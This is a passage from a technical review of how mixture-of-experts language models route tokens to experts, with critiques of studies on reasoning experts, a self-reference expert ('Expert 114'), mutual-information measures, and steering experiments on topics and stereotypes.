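Each token also has the same five experts in every feature's table where it appears. The tables therefore seem to show a word's usual experts across all its occurrences, rather than its experts when it expresses doubt. Some experts appear for almost every token. Across the features for "hypothesis", "approach", "work", "consider", "so" and the identifier code "UUID", for example, expert 15 was in the top five for 56 of 57 tokens, including "floor" and "walls". An expert this common adds overlap to any group of words. The study is illustrative because it covers one environment and one layer, and the researchers chose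 the example words by hand.

### "Cognitive experts"

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, searched for experts by their association with the marker that opens a model's reasoning. For a marker $m$ and an expert $e$, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(m,e) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{p(m,e)}{p(m)\,p(e)}}{-\log_2 p(m,e)}$$

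The score is 0 if the expert and marker occur independently and 1 if they occur only together. To favour experts that start reasoning, the researchers subtracted the scores for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively".

This method gives the highest possible score, 1, to an expert that runs only on the opening marker and never during the reasoning that follows. An expert that runs on every opening marker and on 1 in 32 tokens overall scores about 0.38, assuming answers of 9,219 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The marker also occurs about once per answer, so 30 AIME problems provide only about 30 observations of it.

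In DeepSeek-R1, expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29 were the two highest-ranked experts for both mathematics and physics. Both were also in the top five for chemistry, but neither was for biology. Multiplying their weights by 64 whenever the router selected them raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 83.3%, but the researchers had chosen the multiplier using those same problems. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 73.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Amplifying Qwen3-235B's own pair of experts gained two problems on AIME 2025 and none on AIME 2024.

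These differences are small compared with the variation between settings. With a multiplier of 8, the DeepSeek pair gave no gain on AIME 2024, and a random pair scored between 63.3% and 76.7% depending on the multiplier. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the cognitive expert a hypothetical construct. They found experts linked to a marker that may influence the answer, but did not show that these experts carry out reasoning.

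### What the model is doing in a passage

A better test labels all of the reasoning rather than only its markers. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) collected 330 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B and divided them into 78,955 short segments. GPT-5.5 labelled each segment as one of six behaviours: planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. A linear probe on a single token's router logits in layer 12 predicted the label of that token's segment with an F1 of 0.61, averaged over the six behaviours. Always choosing the most common behaviour would score 0.10, and the best probe on the full hidden state scored 0.66.

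Stock phrases explain only part of this. For whole segments with the same neighbouring context, router features scored 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the tokens' initial embeddings and 0.57 for weighted word counts. Routing still scored 0.68 after the researchers dropped each segment's first five tokens, where words like "Wait" often occur. These controls show that the context of the words matters, but they don't separate a passage's function from its style, because a text classifier that reads whole sentences might also recognise reflection by its phrasing.

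The associations held across subjects. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the ten most strongly associated experts in layer 12 were the same in all six datasets, which covered mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. Editing the selection of behaviour-related experts shortened answers by a median of 30.4% across four models and four benchmarks, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. Equally large random edits lengthened answers in 14 of 16 cases. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng note that this doesn't establish what any one expert controls.

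In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) compared whole phases instead. They logged prompt, reasoning and answer tokens separately in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 878 requests to translate C++ into Python. Reasoning and answers shared many experts, but other experts ran mostly in one phase, and reasoning used a broader range of experts. But the answers consisted of code, so the contrast may reflect the difference between code and written reasoning. Sharma and colleagues present the contrast as descriptive.

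### A 64-axis reading of the reasoning state

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, used routing to reconstruct a more detailed description of the model's state. They started with the Jacobian lens, a tool that relates a hidden state to words the model could produce later. They merged the resulting directions into 64 axes, with names such as "caution", "arithmetic" and "constraint". If the columns of $A$ are the axis directions, the reading of a state $h$ is

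$$J(h) = A^{+}(h-\mu)$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, which allows for axes that aren't perpendicular, and $\mu$ is a fixed offset. The researchers then fitted a penalised linear regression that predicts the average reading over an answer from its routing. For gpt-oss-20b, its inputs were the weighted use of 32 experts in each of three layers and one entropy per layer, or 99 numbers.

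On held-out competition mathematics questions, the median correlation between the reconstructed and original axes was 0.69 to 0.86 across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. Some agreement is expected because the axes and the router logits are both linear readings of hidden states, and because answers on the same topic share words. Chen and colleagues therefore removed from the gpt-oss-20b readings whatever word counts and answer length could predict. Routing explained about 8% of the remaining variation. When they swapped routing records between different answers to the same question, this fell to between 1 and 1.5%.

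The exchanged answers in that comparison all had the same prompt, so routing during generation contains information about an individual answer that neither the prompt nor the answer's word counts provide. The effect is modest, and some of it could still reflect phrasing because word counts ignore order.

Routing also revealed more about the course of the reasoning than about the answer's content. When predicting whether gpt-oss-20b would solve a problem, adding the reconstructed axes to word counts raised the area under the curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.09 to 0.13. Routing alone scored 0.493 at predicting which answer the model would give.

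At the token level, one group of experts was highly active on nearly every "But", "Now", "Wait" and "Alternatively". In one example, its activity peaked on the paragraph break before "But", so the router may respond to a change of direction before the model writes the word. However, the researchers acknowledge that the model's output probabilities largely contain the same information, so the group may follow the next word as much as a decision to reconsider.

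### What a study of generation should record

A claim about routing during generation requires a routing log of the generated tokens, separate from the prompt and template. Avinash's signatures pool the prompt and generation phases and include only 32 generated tokens. In a reasoning model, such a short sample may cover little more than a standard opening. Researchers should log the whole output and mark where the reasoning ends and the final answer begins. They should also record whether the model stopped on its own or reached a length limit, because repetitive text at the end of an unfinished answer can dominate an average.

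The log also has to include the generated text, aligned token by token with the selected experts and preferably the router logits. Without the text, a researcher can't tell whether an expert ran more often because the model was reconsidering or because it wrote "Wait" more often. Recording several answers to each prompt, along with the random seeds and sampling settings, shows how much routing varies when the request stays the same. If routing differs as much between two refusals of one request as between a refusal and a compliant answer, a researcher can't attribute the latter difference to whether the model refused.

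## An expert linked to self-description

When a language model describes its own workings, the topic, register, stance and vocabulary tend to change together. Shorthill tried to separate these signals in two projects in 2026. The first, the LessWrong post on "this system", tested whether changing one word in a prompt changes its routing. The second examined a single expert while the model generated text.

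### "This system" and "a system"

Each prompt in the first project had three paragraphs. The opening and closing paragraphs were the same in every prompt and described transformer routing in general. The middle paragraph used "this system" in one version and "a system" in the other. Shorthill borrowed this arrangement from brain imaging, where a stimulus comes between two control periods.

He ran 30 token-matched pairs through five models and measured routing entropy, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens. He applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size to test whether they tend to go in one direction. A dash in the table means he reports no significant result.

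| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | p, last token | p, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 512 | 10 | 0.000089 | 0.0000000056 |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 0.00046 | 0.000044 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 256 | 8 | 0.011 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 256 | 8 | – | 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | – | 0.021 |

The smallest value, 0.0000000056, is $6/2^{30}$, where $2^{30}$ is the number of possible patterns of plus and minus signs among 30 differences. In the exact form of the test, this value means that 29 of the 30 pairs changed in the same direction and the one exception was very small.

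However, the test measures how consistent these changes are, and the post doesn't give their size. This matters most for the all-token average, because it includes the changed word. Suppose "this" always has a routing entropy 0.05 higher than "a". In a 500-token prompt, that raises the average by only 0.0001, but a rise in every pair is enough for a tiny p-value. The last token avoids this problem because it is the same in both versions. R1 and gpt-oss-120b showed an effect only on the all-token average. Leaving the changed word out of that average would make their results more convincing.

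Shorthill counts a model as a success if either of two measures is significant, which raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to as much as 10% per model. When the p-values are doubled to correct for this, all five models still pass, though gpt-oss-120b only narrowly, at 0.042. Correcting for all ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.005, and V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b no longer pass. Five false positives would be very unlikely, so the choice between two measures can't explain the whole pattern.

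The five results are also less independent than they appear. R1 and V3.1 share an architecture, and all five models read the same 30 prompts. A flaw in the prompts would therefore affect every result, as prompt length did in his earlier experiments. A replication should show an effect in the same direction, but the post gives the direction only for GLM-5, where entropy was higher with "this" in 23 of 30 pairs.

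### The two controls

Shorthill first tested whether "this" was merely a trigger word by replacing "this paradox" with "a paradox" in 30 pairs of texts about subjects such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Escher's impossible staircases. In V3.1, the count was 14 of 30 (p = 0.685), close to an even split.

A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the two effects differ. Shorthill therefore compared the two sets of differences directly, and found p = 0.025 and a Cohen's d of 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation:

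$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

With 30 pairs in each set, the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. He also ran this control only on V3.1, which had one of the two weakest main results. Qwen3.5-397B had the strongest and would have been a more sensitive test.

The second control replaced "this" with "your". In GLM-5, entropy was higher with "your" than with "a" in 24 of 30 pairs (p = 0.00073), while "your" and "this" didn't differ detectably (p = 0.40). Shorthill also reports that "your" had a last-token effect in R1 (p = 0.031), slightly stronger than the effect of "this".

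These results are evidence against "this" being the only trigger word, but "this system" and "your system" both refer to a particular system, whereas "a system" introduces an unspecified one. "This system" can also refer to the transformer in the opening paragraph, which need not be the model reading the prompt. The first control used "this paradox", which has nothing to refer to in a paragraph about routing, so it removed the link to the earlier text as well as the self-reference.

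Two more versions would help separate these explanations. One would use "her system", which also refers to a particular system, but not to the model. The other would open with a paragraph about a heating system, so that "this system" clearly referred to the heating system. If entropy rose in these versions too, self-reference would not be the cause.

### Reading only, with compressed models

The models read these prompts but generated nothing, so the results concern text about a system, not a model's description of itself. Shorthill also measured only entropy, so he couldn't identify an expert linked to self-reference.

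Shorthill ran three of the five models with about two bits per weight, and gpt-oss-120b with about four. Storing weights with fewer bits (quantization) saves memory but can change routing. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantized OLMoE to four bits and found that, on average, 0.53 of the eight experts selected for each token changed. When they made the original model follow the changed selections, it lost only 2.7% as much quality as the quantized model had. Routing can therefore change even when output stays good. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that at three bits, changed selections significantly worsened the predictions of Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE.

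Both versions of each prompt went through the same quantized model, so quantization doesn't explain a consistent difference between them. But the original models might not show the same difference.

Shorthill says he is not a machine-learning researcher. He did the work in ten days with AI help in the research and writing, and spent under $600 on computing. LessWrong attached the notice "Insufficient Quality for AI Content" to the post. He published the prompts, analysis scripts and results so others can check the work. He does not claim to have found self-awareness.

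### Expert 114

His second project is *Expert 114*, a June 2026 preprint about one expert in layer 14 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. According to Qwen, the model's developer, it has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts and a shared expert. Each token uses 8 of the routed experts in a layer plus the shared one. Shorthill published the preprint himself, and no independent replication is known. The abstract gives the main results but not the texts or sample sizes behind them.

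A Reddit journal about the same expert isn't independent support either, because it appears to describe the same line of work. According to PulseAugur's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B router shows specific expert for self-reflection*, the journal's author dated it 6 June 2026 and presented it as an experiment history, "not a publication claim".

The preprint concerns what it calls "inhabited self-examination", generated text in which the model speaks from inside a point of view about its own processing. Shorthill compared this with control texts that used similar words. To find what the expert responds to, he recorded hidden states $x_t$ and the expert's router logits $z_{114,t}$, then used least squares to find the vector that best predicts one from the other:

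$$\hat{w}_{114} = \arg\min_w \sum_t \left(w \cdot x_t - z_{114,t}\right)^2$$

The logit is the dot product of the hidden state and the expert's router row, so this method can recover the row. It needs at least 2,048 independent hidden states, one for each dimension, recorded as the router receives them. If the preprint's states were recorded before the layer normalised them, the result is an approximation. Reading the row directly from the published weights would avoid the estimate. A hidden state's score on the preprint's "axis" is its projection onto this row, so the score measures how strongly the router favours Expert 114.

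On this axis, self-examination texts and controls differed by a Cohen's d of 3.88, and their scores did not overlap. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a random self-examination text would outscore a random control 99.7% of the time. Shorthill had earlier reported that the expert received 21.68 times as much router weight, but moved this figure to a footnote because the top-k cut-off inflates such ratios.

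The separation is very large, but its size may depend on how he found the expert. If he picked it from the model's 10,240 routed experts because it separated these same texts, the separation would probably be smaller on new texts. Other experts may also separate the original texts. As Wang and colleagues argue, routing reflects the geometry of the hidden states, so texts with distinctive hidden states can shift many logits at once. The scores of the other 255 experts in layer 14 would show whether Expert 114 is unusual.

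### A similar separation without experts

Large differences of this kind also occur in dense models. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B use the word "glint" in writing about its own processing and about a sunrise over a lake. The word's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.97 within each context and 0.53 between the two. Dadfar subtracted one context's average hidden state from the other's to get a direction. Along this direction, 20 new introspective prompts differed from 20 other new prompts by a Cohen's d of 4.27.

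A model can therefore represent the difference without an introspection expert. If the hidden states of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B contain a similar direction, any expert whose router row partly aligns with it will appear to detect introspection.

Dadfar's comparison also doesn't separate content from style. One introspective prompt is about what happens inside the model when it processes the question "What are you?", and one of the non-introspective prompts is about what happens when water freezes. They differ in referent, topic and register. The only prompt in the overlap between the groups was a non-introspective one about computer processors. Dadfar attributes its high score to frequent use of the word "processing", so vocabulary evidently contributed to the measure. Like Shorthill's work, the study has a single independent author.

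### What the preprint rules out

*Expert 114* reports that the axis is distinct from five other properties, each of which often accompanies self-description:

| Property | Why it could produce the same result |
|---|---|
| Denying or affirming | Models often deny having experiences when they discuss themselves. |
| Refusal and safety behaviour | Refusals also describe what the model can or can't do. |
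| Topic | Self-examination often mentions AI and computation. |
| Grammatical person | Self-examination usually says "I". |
| Next-token entropy | Unusual introspective text may be harder to predict. |

If the tests hold up, they exclude several simple explanations, such as an expert for the word "I", which should respond to any first-person text. But the abstract gives no effect sizes for these comparisons, so it's unclear whether the axis doesn't respond to these properties at all or only responds to them less.

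In another test, texts about a rock and a thermostat scored higher than texts about a cat. Shorthill concludes that the axis doesn't follow how sentient the described thing appears to be, since the cat should then have scored highest. The ranking counts against that explanation, but there are only three examples, and they may differ in other ways. For example, a rock does very little, so a text written from its point of view has to dwell on its inner state, while a text about a cat can also narrate its hunting, eating and sleeping.

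### Injecting the register and forcing the expert

Two interventions tested whether Expert 114 produces the introspective register or only responds to it. In the first, Shorthill added the direction associated with the register to the hidden state after the layer-14 router had already chosen experts for the current token. This was enough to make the model write in that register, so the register could arise without the router first selecting Expert 114 for that token. The expert may still have run on later tokens, once the generated text had become introspective.

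In the second, he forced the expert to run. This alone didn't produce the same effect, so he describes the expert as a readout of the register rather than a demonstrated controller. That is reasonable, but the expert may still contribute, since it might need suitable hidden states or the help of other experts to have an effect. Preventing it from running while the model writes introspectively would test whether the register depends on it, but the preprint doesn't include that test.

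The expert's logit also fell a few tokens before some texts visibly broke down. This is also consistent with the logit being a readout of the hidden states, which may leave the introspective register before the words become obviously incoherent. To judge whether the fall predicts a breakdown, a researcher would need to know how often the logit falls in texts that remain coherent.

### Why expert numbers don't transfer

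Shorthill then looked for the same behaviour in the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In that model, expert 114 seemed to be linked to computer science, and its response was suppressed by the control that had strengthened it in the 35B model. Shorthill treats this as evidence that the role is specific to one model.

However, there is no special reason to expect the expert with the same number in the larger model to share the role. Swapping the numbers of two experts in a layer, along with their router rows, leaves the model's output unchanged. Expert numbers therefore don't correspond between separately trained models, and even in a second training run of the 35B model, a different expert could take on the role. It is better to test whether any expert in the larger model behaves similarly. Shorthill names expert 48 as a candidate but hasn't validated it.

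### Register or referent?

*Expert 114* calls the expert a register detector, but it also states that the controlled variable is the referent, the model's own interior, and that the response is stronger when the examination is more intense. These are different claims, since register is style and the referent is content.

The rock and thermostat results favour register if the texts were monologues in which those objects examine themselves, because the axis would then have responded to text that wasn't about the model. If the texts compared the model's interior with these objects, they could still have been about the model. The abstract doesn't specify which kind of text was used.

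Crossed prompts would give a clearer answer. A researcher could use teacher forcing to feed the model the same sentences after two different requests. The invented sentences below could describe either the model or a bank clerk who answers customers' questions.

| Sentence fed to the model | After "Describe how you answer questions" | After "Write as a bank clerk describing how he answers questions" |
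|---|---|---|
| Something in me hesitates before each answer, and I can't find where it begins. | the model, introspective | the clerk, introspective |
| Before each answer, I compare several options and choose the likeliest one. | the model, plain | the clerk, plain |

Both sentences describe an inner process, and each has the same words in both columns. If Expert 114 follows the referent, its logit should be higher in the column about the model for both sentences. If it follows register, its logit should be higher for the introspective sentence in both columns. If its logit is high only when the model describes itself introspectively, that would mean the expert responds to both together.

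The test would need many sentences and requests of equal token length. Some introspective sentences should avoid typical words such as "notice", "something" and "processing", in case the expert responds to those words. The researcher should also repeat the sentences after a neutral request, to separate the effect of the request from that of the answer.

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than those in dense networks, especially when a model runs a small share of its experts. A narrow role is therefore plausible for Expert 114, whose model runs 8 of 256. But Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert can combine several unrelated specialties. Ranking passages from a large web corpus by Expert 114's logit could reveal specialties that tests built around self-examination would miss. If human diaries and confessional poems ranked highest, the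 expert would follow an introspective register, whether or not the text was about the model.

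## Which signal predicts routing best, and which matters causally

Ranking passages by Expert 114's logit would help establish what that expert responds to, but not how much of the model's routing depends on an introspective register or whether the expert helps produce one. These are separate claims. A label such as "introspective" or "code" can be read from routing if a classifier can recover it from the selected experts. The label explains routing if knowing it lets you predict much of the expert selection. An expert helps produce a behaviour if adding or removing that expert changes the behaviour.

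### Reading a label and explaining the selection

A layer could run 8 experts for each token, with seven the same for every token and the eighth depending on the prompt category, one expert for each of four categories. A classifier given the selected experts would identify the category every time, even though the category determines only one of the eight. Avinash's category classifier likewise doesn't show how much of the routing depends on category.

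Both claims can use the same quantity, the mutual information between the selected experts $R$ and the category $C$, divided by a different entropy in each case:

$$\text{share of the label revealed} = \frac{I(R;C)}{H(C)}, \qquad \text{share of routing explained} = \frac{I(R;C)}{H(R)}$$

If the four categories are equally common, $H(C)$ is 2 bits. If the other seven experts now vary with the word, in 64 equally common combinations independent of the category, they add 6 bits, so $H(R)$ is 8 bits. Routing still reveals 2/2 = 100% of the label, but the label explains only 2/8 = 25% of routing. In the original version, the seven experts never change, so they add no entropy and the category explains all the variation in routing. The entropy share should therefore be reported together with how many of the selected experts vary.

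A label can explain very little of each expert selection and still be easy to predict from the routing of a whole prompt. *Elastic MoE* (2025) reports a mutual information of 0.0473 between expert use and three task domains (mathematics, common sense and code) in its baseline model. If the domains are equally common, that is 3 or 4% of the maximum, depending on the base of the logarithm. But OLMoE makes 4,096 selections for 32 tokens, and a classifier can detect a weak preference when it is repeated over thousands of selections.

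Routing can also have far more entropy than any label. In gpt-oss-20b, a word carries at most 17.6 bits, while Nuriyev and Kulp measured a total of 206 bits for routing. If the layers were independent, word identity could explain at most 9% of the complete expert path, even if a decoder recovered every word. The layers overlap, so the true ceiling is higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Holding the word fixed

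Categories differ in vocabulary, so the more useful quantity is the information that the category adds once the token $T$ is known. For a single selected expert $E$, this is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(E;C \mid T) = H(E \mid T) - H(E \mid T, C)$$

Dividing it by $H(E \mid T)$ gives the share of the remaining variation that the category explains.

In this invented example, two layers each run one of two experts on each word. The words "return" and "said" are equally common. "Return" occurs in code 80% of the time and in stories 20% of the time, and these shares are reversed for "said". The table gives the share of occurrences on which expert 1 runs.

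| Invented example | "return" in code | "return" in stories | "said" in code | "said" in stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Layer B | 74% | 26% | 74% | 26% |

In both layers, expert 1 runs on 74% of code tokens and 26% of story tokens. The mutual information between expert and category is 0.17 bits in each layer, or 17% of the 1-bit routing entropy. By this measure alone, the layers are equally sensitive to category. But in layer A the expert depends only on the word, so the mutual information conditional on the word is 0. In layer B it is 0.94 − 0.83 = 0.11 bits, or 12% of the routing entropy that remains once the word is known.

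If a word always has the same label, as when "were" always counts as an auxiliary verb, the conditional value is 0 whatever the router does. This is close to the case in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, which lists only 17 to 46 distinct tokens in each of several sets of 500 to 3,000 test sentences. Its peak mutual information values of 0.115 and 0.260 would be at least 5.5% and 12.5% of routing entropy, assuming natural logarithms.

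Conditioning can also raise mutual information. When the same study conditioned on language, its peak values rose to 0.124 and 0.379. This happens if the router sends the same category to different experts in English and German, because pooling the two languages then obscures both patterns.

Small samples inflate mutual information as well as the divergence. With 64 experts and four categories, a word that occurs 1,000 times would show about 0.14 bits of mutual information by chance. Conditioning on the token divides the data into thousands of these small samples. One remedy is to shuffle the expert assignments, recompute the score and subtract the result from the original score. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) does this for the match between experts and clusters of tokens with similar meanings. After the correction, a normalised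 score ranged from 0.0006 to 0.143 across four router designs. The router's design can therefore greatly affect how well routing tracks meaning, though these scores don't compare meaning with any other signal.

### Several signals in one model

No published study appears to have measured word, sense, topic, language, register and stance in one model with the same conditional measure. A few studies compare two or three of these signals, and their comparisons are better evidence than any set of figures taken from different papers.

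Hayashi and colleagues come closest to a crossed design. They compared the same tokens with different tokens, and programs that compile to identical instructions with programs that don't. The cells give the Jaccard similarity of the selected experts, averaged over layers.

| | Same token | Different tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compiled program | 0.649 | 0.179 | 0.414 |
| Different compiled programs | 0.483 | 0.175 | 0.329 |
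| Average | 0.566 | 0.177 | |

Sharing a token raises routing similarity by 0.39, and sharing a program raises it by 0.085. Sharing a program has almost no effect unless the tokens also match, in which case it adds 0.17. This is unsurprising because equivalent programs differ almost entirely in their comments and blank lines, which have little to do with the surrounding code. From layer 0 to layer 20, the token's effect falls from 0.67 to 0.31 and the program's rises from 0.05 to 0.09. All the texts were sorting programs, so the contexts varied very little. Context would probably have a larger effect across texts as different as poems and contracts.

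Another approach is to fix the token a model writes and vary the text before it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, recorded which experts ran when a Qwen model was about to write its end-of-turn marker in answers to ten mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of an answer's nearest neighbours in routing space belonged to a different problem. At the marker that opens the final answer in gpt-oss, fewer than 1% of neighbours came from a different reasoning-effort setting. But these experts ran on the token before the marker, which can differ between answers, so the experiment does not control for the token that the router processes.

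Zhou and colleagues came closest to a conditional test of prompt category. They compared routing on shared tokens, and most of the separation between groups of texts remained.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether routing follows word class or word frequency, which are easy to confuse because function words such as "the" are also the most common words. In their own small model, frequent content words such as "time" were routed more like rare content words than like function words in all eight layers, and increasingly so with depth. The router also separated 15 pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies.

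Their test of word sense is much more limited, with a single pair of phrases. They put "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank, and report that 86% of the experts differed, so the two uses shared one of the four experts selected for each. They don't report the overlap for "bank" in two different sentences about rivers.

### The signals side by side

The table lists results for each signal. "Routing to signal" means a classifier or decoder recovered the signal from the experts, and "signal to routing" means researchers varied the signal and measured the change in routing.

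| Signal | Model | Measure and result | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | gpt-oss-20b | 63.1% of tokens identified from their own selections | routing to signal | Nuriyev and Kulp |
| Word | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Jaccard similarity of 0.48 for the same token, 0.18 for different ones, in different programs | signal to routing | Hayashi and colleagues |
| Word class | Phi-3.5-MoE, the best of six | 89% accuracy over 15 classes, against 18% for guessing | routing to signal | Antoine and colleagues |
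| Sense | six models | normalised overlap higher by roughly 0.06 at most when the sense is the same | signal to routing | *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* |
| Category | OLMoE | 92.5% accuracy over four categories, against 25% for guessing | routing to signal | Avinash |
| Category | a baseline model | mutual information of 0.047 over three domains | both | *Elastic MoE* |
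| Language | Qwen3-30B-A3B | divergence from English high in early and late layers, low in between | signal to routing | Bandarkar and colleagues |
| Stance towards a document | Qwen3-30B-A3B | difference in selection frequency with and without the document | signal to routing | Fayyaz and colleagues |
| Self-reference | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Cohen's d of 3.88 along one expert's router row | signal to routing | *Expert 114* |

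Most of these entries can't be ranked against each other. Reaching 92.5% accuracy over four categories is easier than reaching 63.1% over about 200,000 tokens, and the 92.5% result uses a whole prompt instead of one position. The sense result is an average over ordinary experts, while the self-reference result describes a single expert. The stance entry only records whether a document was present.

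Even two mutual information values are hard to compare across models. In the bilingual study, selecting four experts instead of three roughly doubled the peak, to 0.238, with the same texts and categories.

The evidence best supports word identity as the strongest predictor of routing within single models, though its lead narrows in the middle layers. No study has controlled wording well enough to tell whether register, stance and self-reference explain any routing beyond what the words expressing them explain.

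### Steering a small model towards a topic

Predictive strength doesn't settle what an expert does for the output, which only an intervention can test. Ternovtsii and Bilak designed their model to make such interventions easy to interpret. It has 76 to 84 million parameters, depending on the version, and 8 layers of 1,024 very small experts. Each expert reads one direction $d_i$ of the hidden state and writes one direction $u_i$:

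$$E_i(h) = u_i \, \phi(d_i \cdot h)$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Comparing $u_i$ with the model's output vocabulary shows which words the expert promotes. For one expert in the last layer, the top words include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The researchers inspected the experts and judged that about 15% had one clear theme.

The router places each token at a position $q$ in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose centres $c_i$ point in the most similar directions. To steer the model, the researchers shift the position towards the centre of a chosen expert:

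$$q' = \frac{q + \lambda c_{\text{target}}}{\lVert q + \lambda c_{\text{target}} \rVert}$$

They also blocked single experts. The table gives the resulting relative change in the probability of each category's words, on prompts that suited the category.

| Words | Steering towards an expert, $\lambda = 1$ | Blocking one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | +191% | −33.7% |
| Geographic | +41% | −23.2% |
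| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% |
| Discourse connectives | +7% | −0.4% |

On a wider set of 44 prompts, some of them unrelated to time, steering raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321%, and the probability rose on all but one prompt. These are relative changes, so a probability of 1% would rise to about 4%. On suitable prompts, the probability rose from 17% to 49%, which is also large in absolute terms.

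Blocking did almost nothing for two of the four categories, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak control because the model makes only about 12 selections among a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert is usually inactive. A fair control would block another expert that was active on the same prompt. Rewriting an expert's output direction gives better evidence. Doing this to the geographic expert reduced the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and didn't change it on control prompts.

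These results show that selecting certain experts changes the output in the direction their labels suggest. The design makes this likely, because each expert's label comes from the direction it writes. Experts in large models write many directions, and their effects may be less uniform. Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered a version with an ordinary linear router by adding a constant to one expert's logit, which raised geographic words by 293%. So steering doesn't require the special router, though they still had to run test prompts to find the right expert.

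Steering can also weaken when it targets two experts in the same layer. Pushing towards a temporal and a geographic expert together cut the temporal effect from +567% to +41%, because each push moves the token's position relative to every centre. When the experts were in different layers, most of the effect remained.

### Demographic routing without control

An expert that responds to a signal may have little influence on the related behaviour. *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested this with demographic words. The study compared how models routed prompts such as "The nurse said that" and versions that specified the nurse's gender, race, religion or nationality. All five models routed the two kinds of prompt differently, with a median Jensen–Shannon divergence ranging from 0.013 in Mixtral to 0.090 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

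Part of the divergence may come from imperfectly matched prompts, since the added word made them 1.2 to 1.7 tokens longer on average and one template had no neutral version. The intervention is still informative because it starts with the experts already identified as sensitive and tests what they control.

Each expert received a sensitivity score $\hat{\varphi}_i$ between 0 and 1, based on how much its use changed with the demographic word. The researchers then lowered the router's shares in proportion to that score before top-k selection:

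$$p'_i \propto p_i \, \max(1 - \lambda \hat{\varphi}_i,\, 0)$$

They measured the effect with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. A model with no preference for stereotypes would favour that sentence in half the pairs.

| Model | Layers changed | Tokens with a new expert set | Preference for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
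| OLMoE | 1 of 16 | 99.7% | 68.4% → 67.8% |
| Mixtral | 3 of 32 | 17.3% | 67.0% → 66.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1 of 24 | 60.7% | 65.6% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 48 | 99.4% | 60.5% → 59.7% |

In DeepSeekMoE, no tested reweighting strength did better than leaving the model unchanged. For the other four models, the confidence intervals exclude any reduction in the preference larger than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Reweighting by random scores changed the preference by similar amounts. Lee and colleagues also scored generated text for toxicity, negative terms and overlap with stereotyped sentences, and found no consistent change.

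The researchers chose the layers and strengths partly on the same sentence pairs they used for evaluation. This overlap would normally exaggerate a benefit, so it strengthens the evidence that the effects are small. An earlier version, *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, reported a 4.4-point reduction for OLMoE and a 6.3-point loss on a truthfulness test. The reduction shrank to 0.6 points under the revised procedure, so the OLMoE estimate depends heavily on the method.

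Routing can change without changing the output. *Router Drift Control* (2026) constructs a case in which two selections differ in one expert, but the two differing experts give identical outputs for the token, so the layer's output is the same. Trained experts are rarely identical, but they may be similar enough for other layers to compensate for the difference.

Routing may still play a role in stereotypes despite this result. Lee and colleagues changed at most three layers, and they chose experts for their response to a demographic word. An expert that responds to the word "female" may only be processing an adjective. The steering by Fayyaz and colleagues had larger effects, perhaps because they deactivated hundreds of experts and chose ones that responded to the document they wanted the model to use more or less.

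### Expert use and the effect of removal

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked a more general question: whether any common summary of an expert's activity predicts what happens without it. They tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on Wikipedia text, with four summaries for each expert: how often it runs, its average router weight when it runs, the average size of its activations and how much they vary. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the experts that were running by one of these summaries. They removed the top-ranked expert, restored it, removed the bottom-ranked one, and compared the increases in prediction loss:

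$$\Delta = \left(L_{\text{without top}} - L\right) - \left(L_{\text{without bottom}} - L\right)$$

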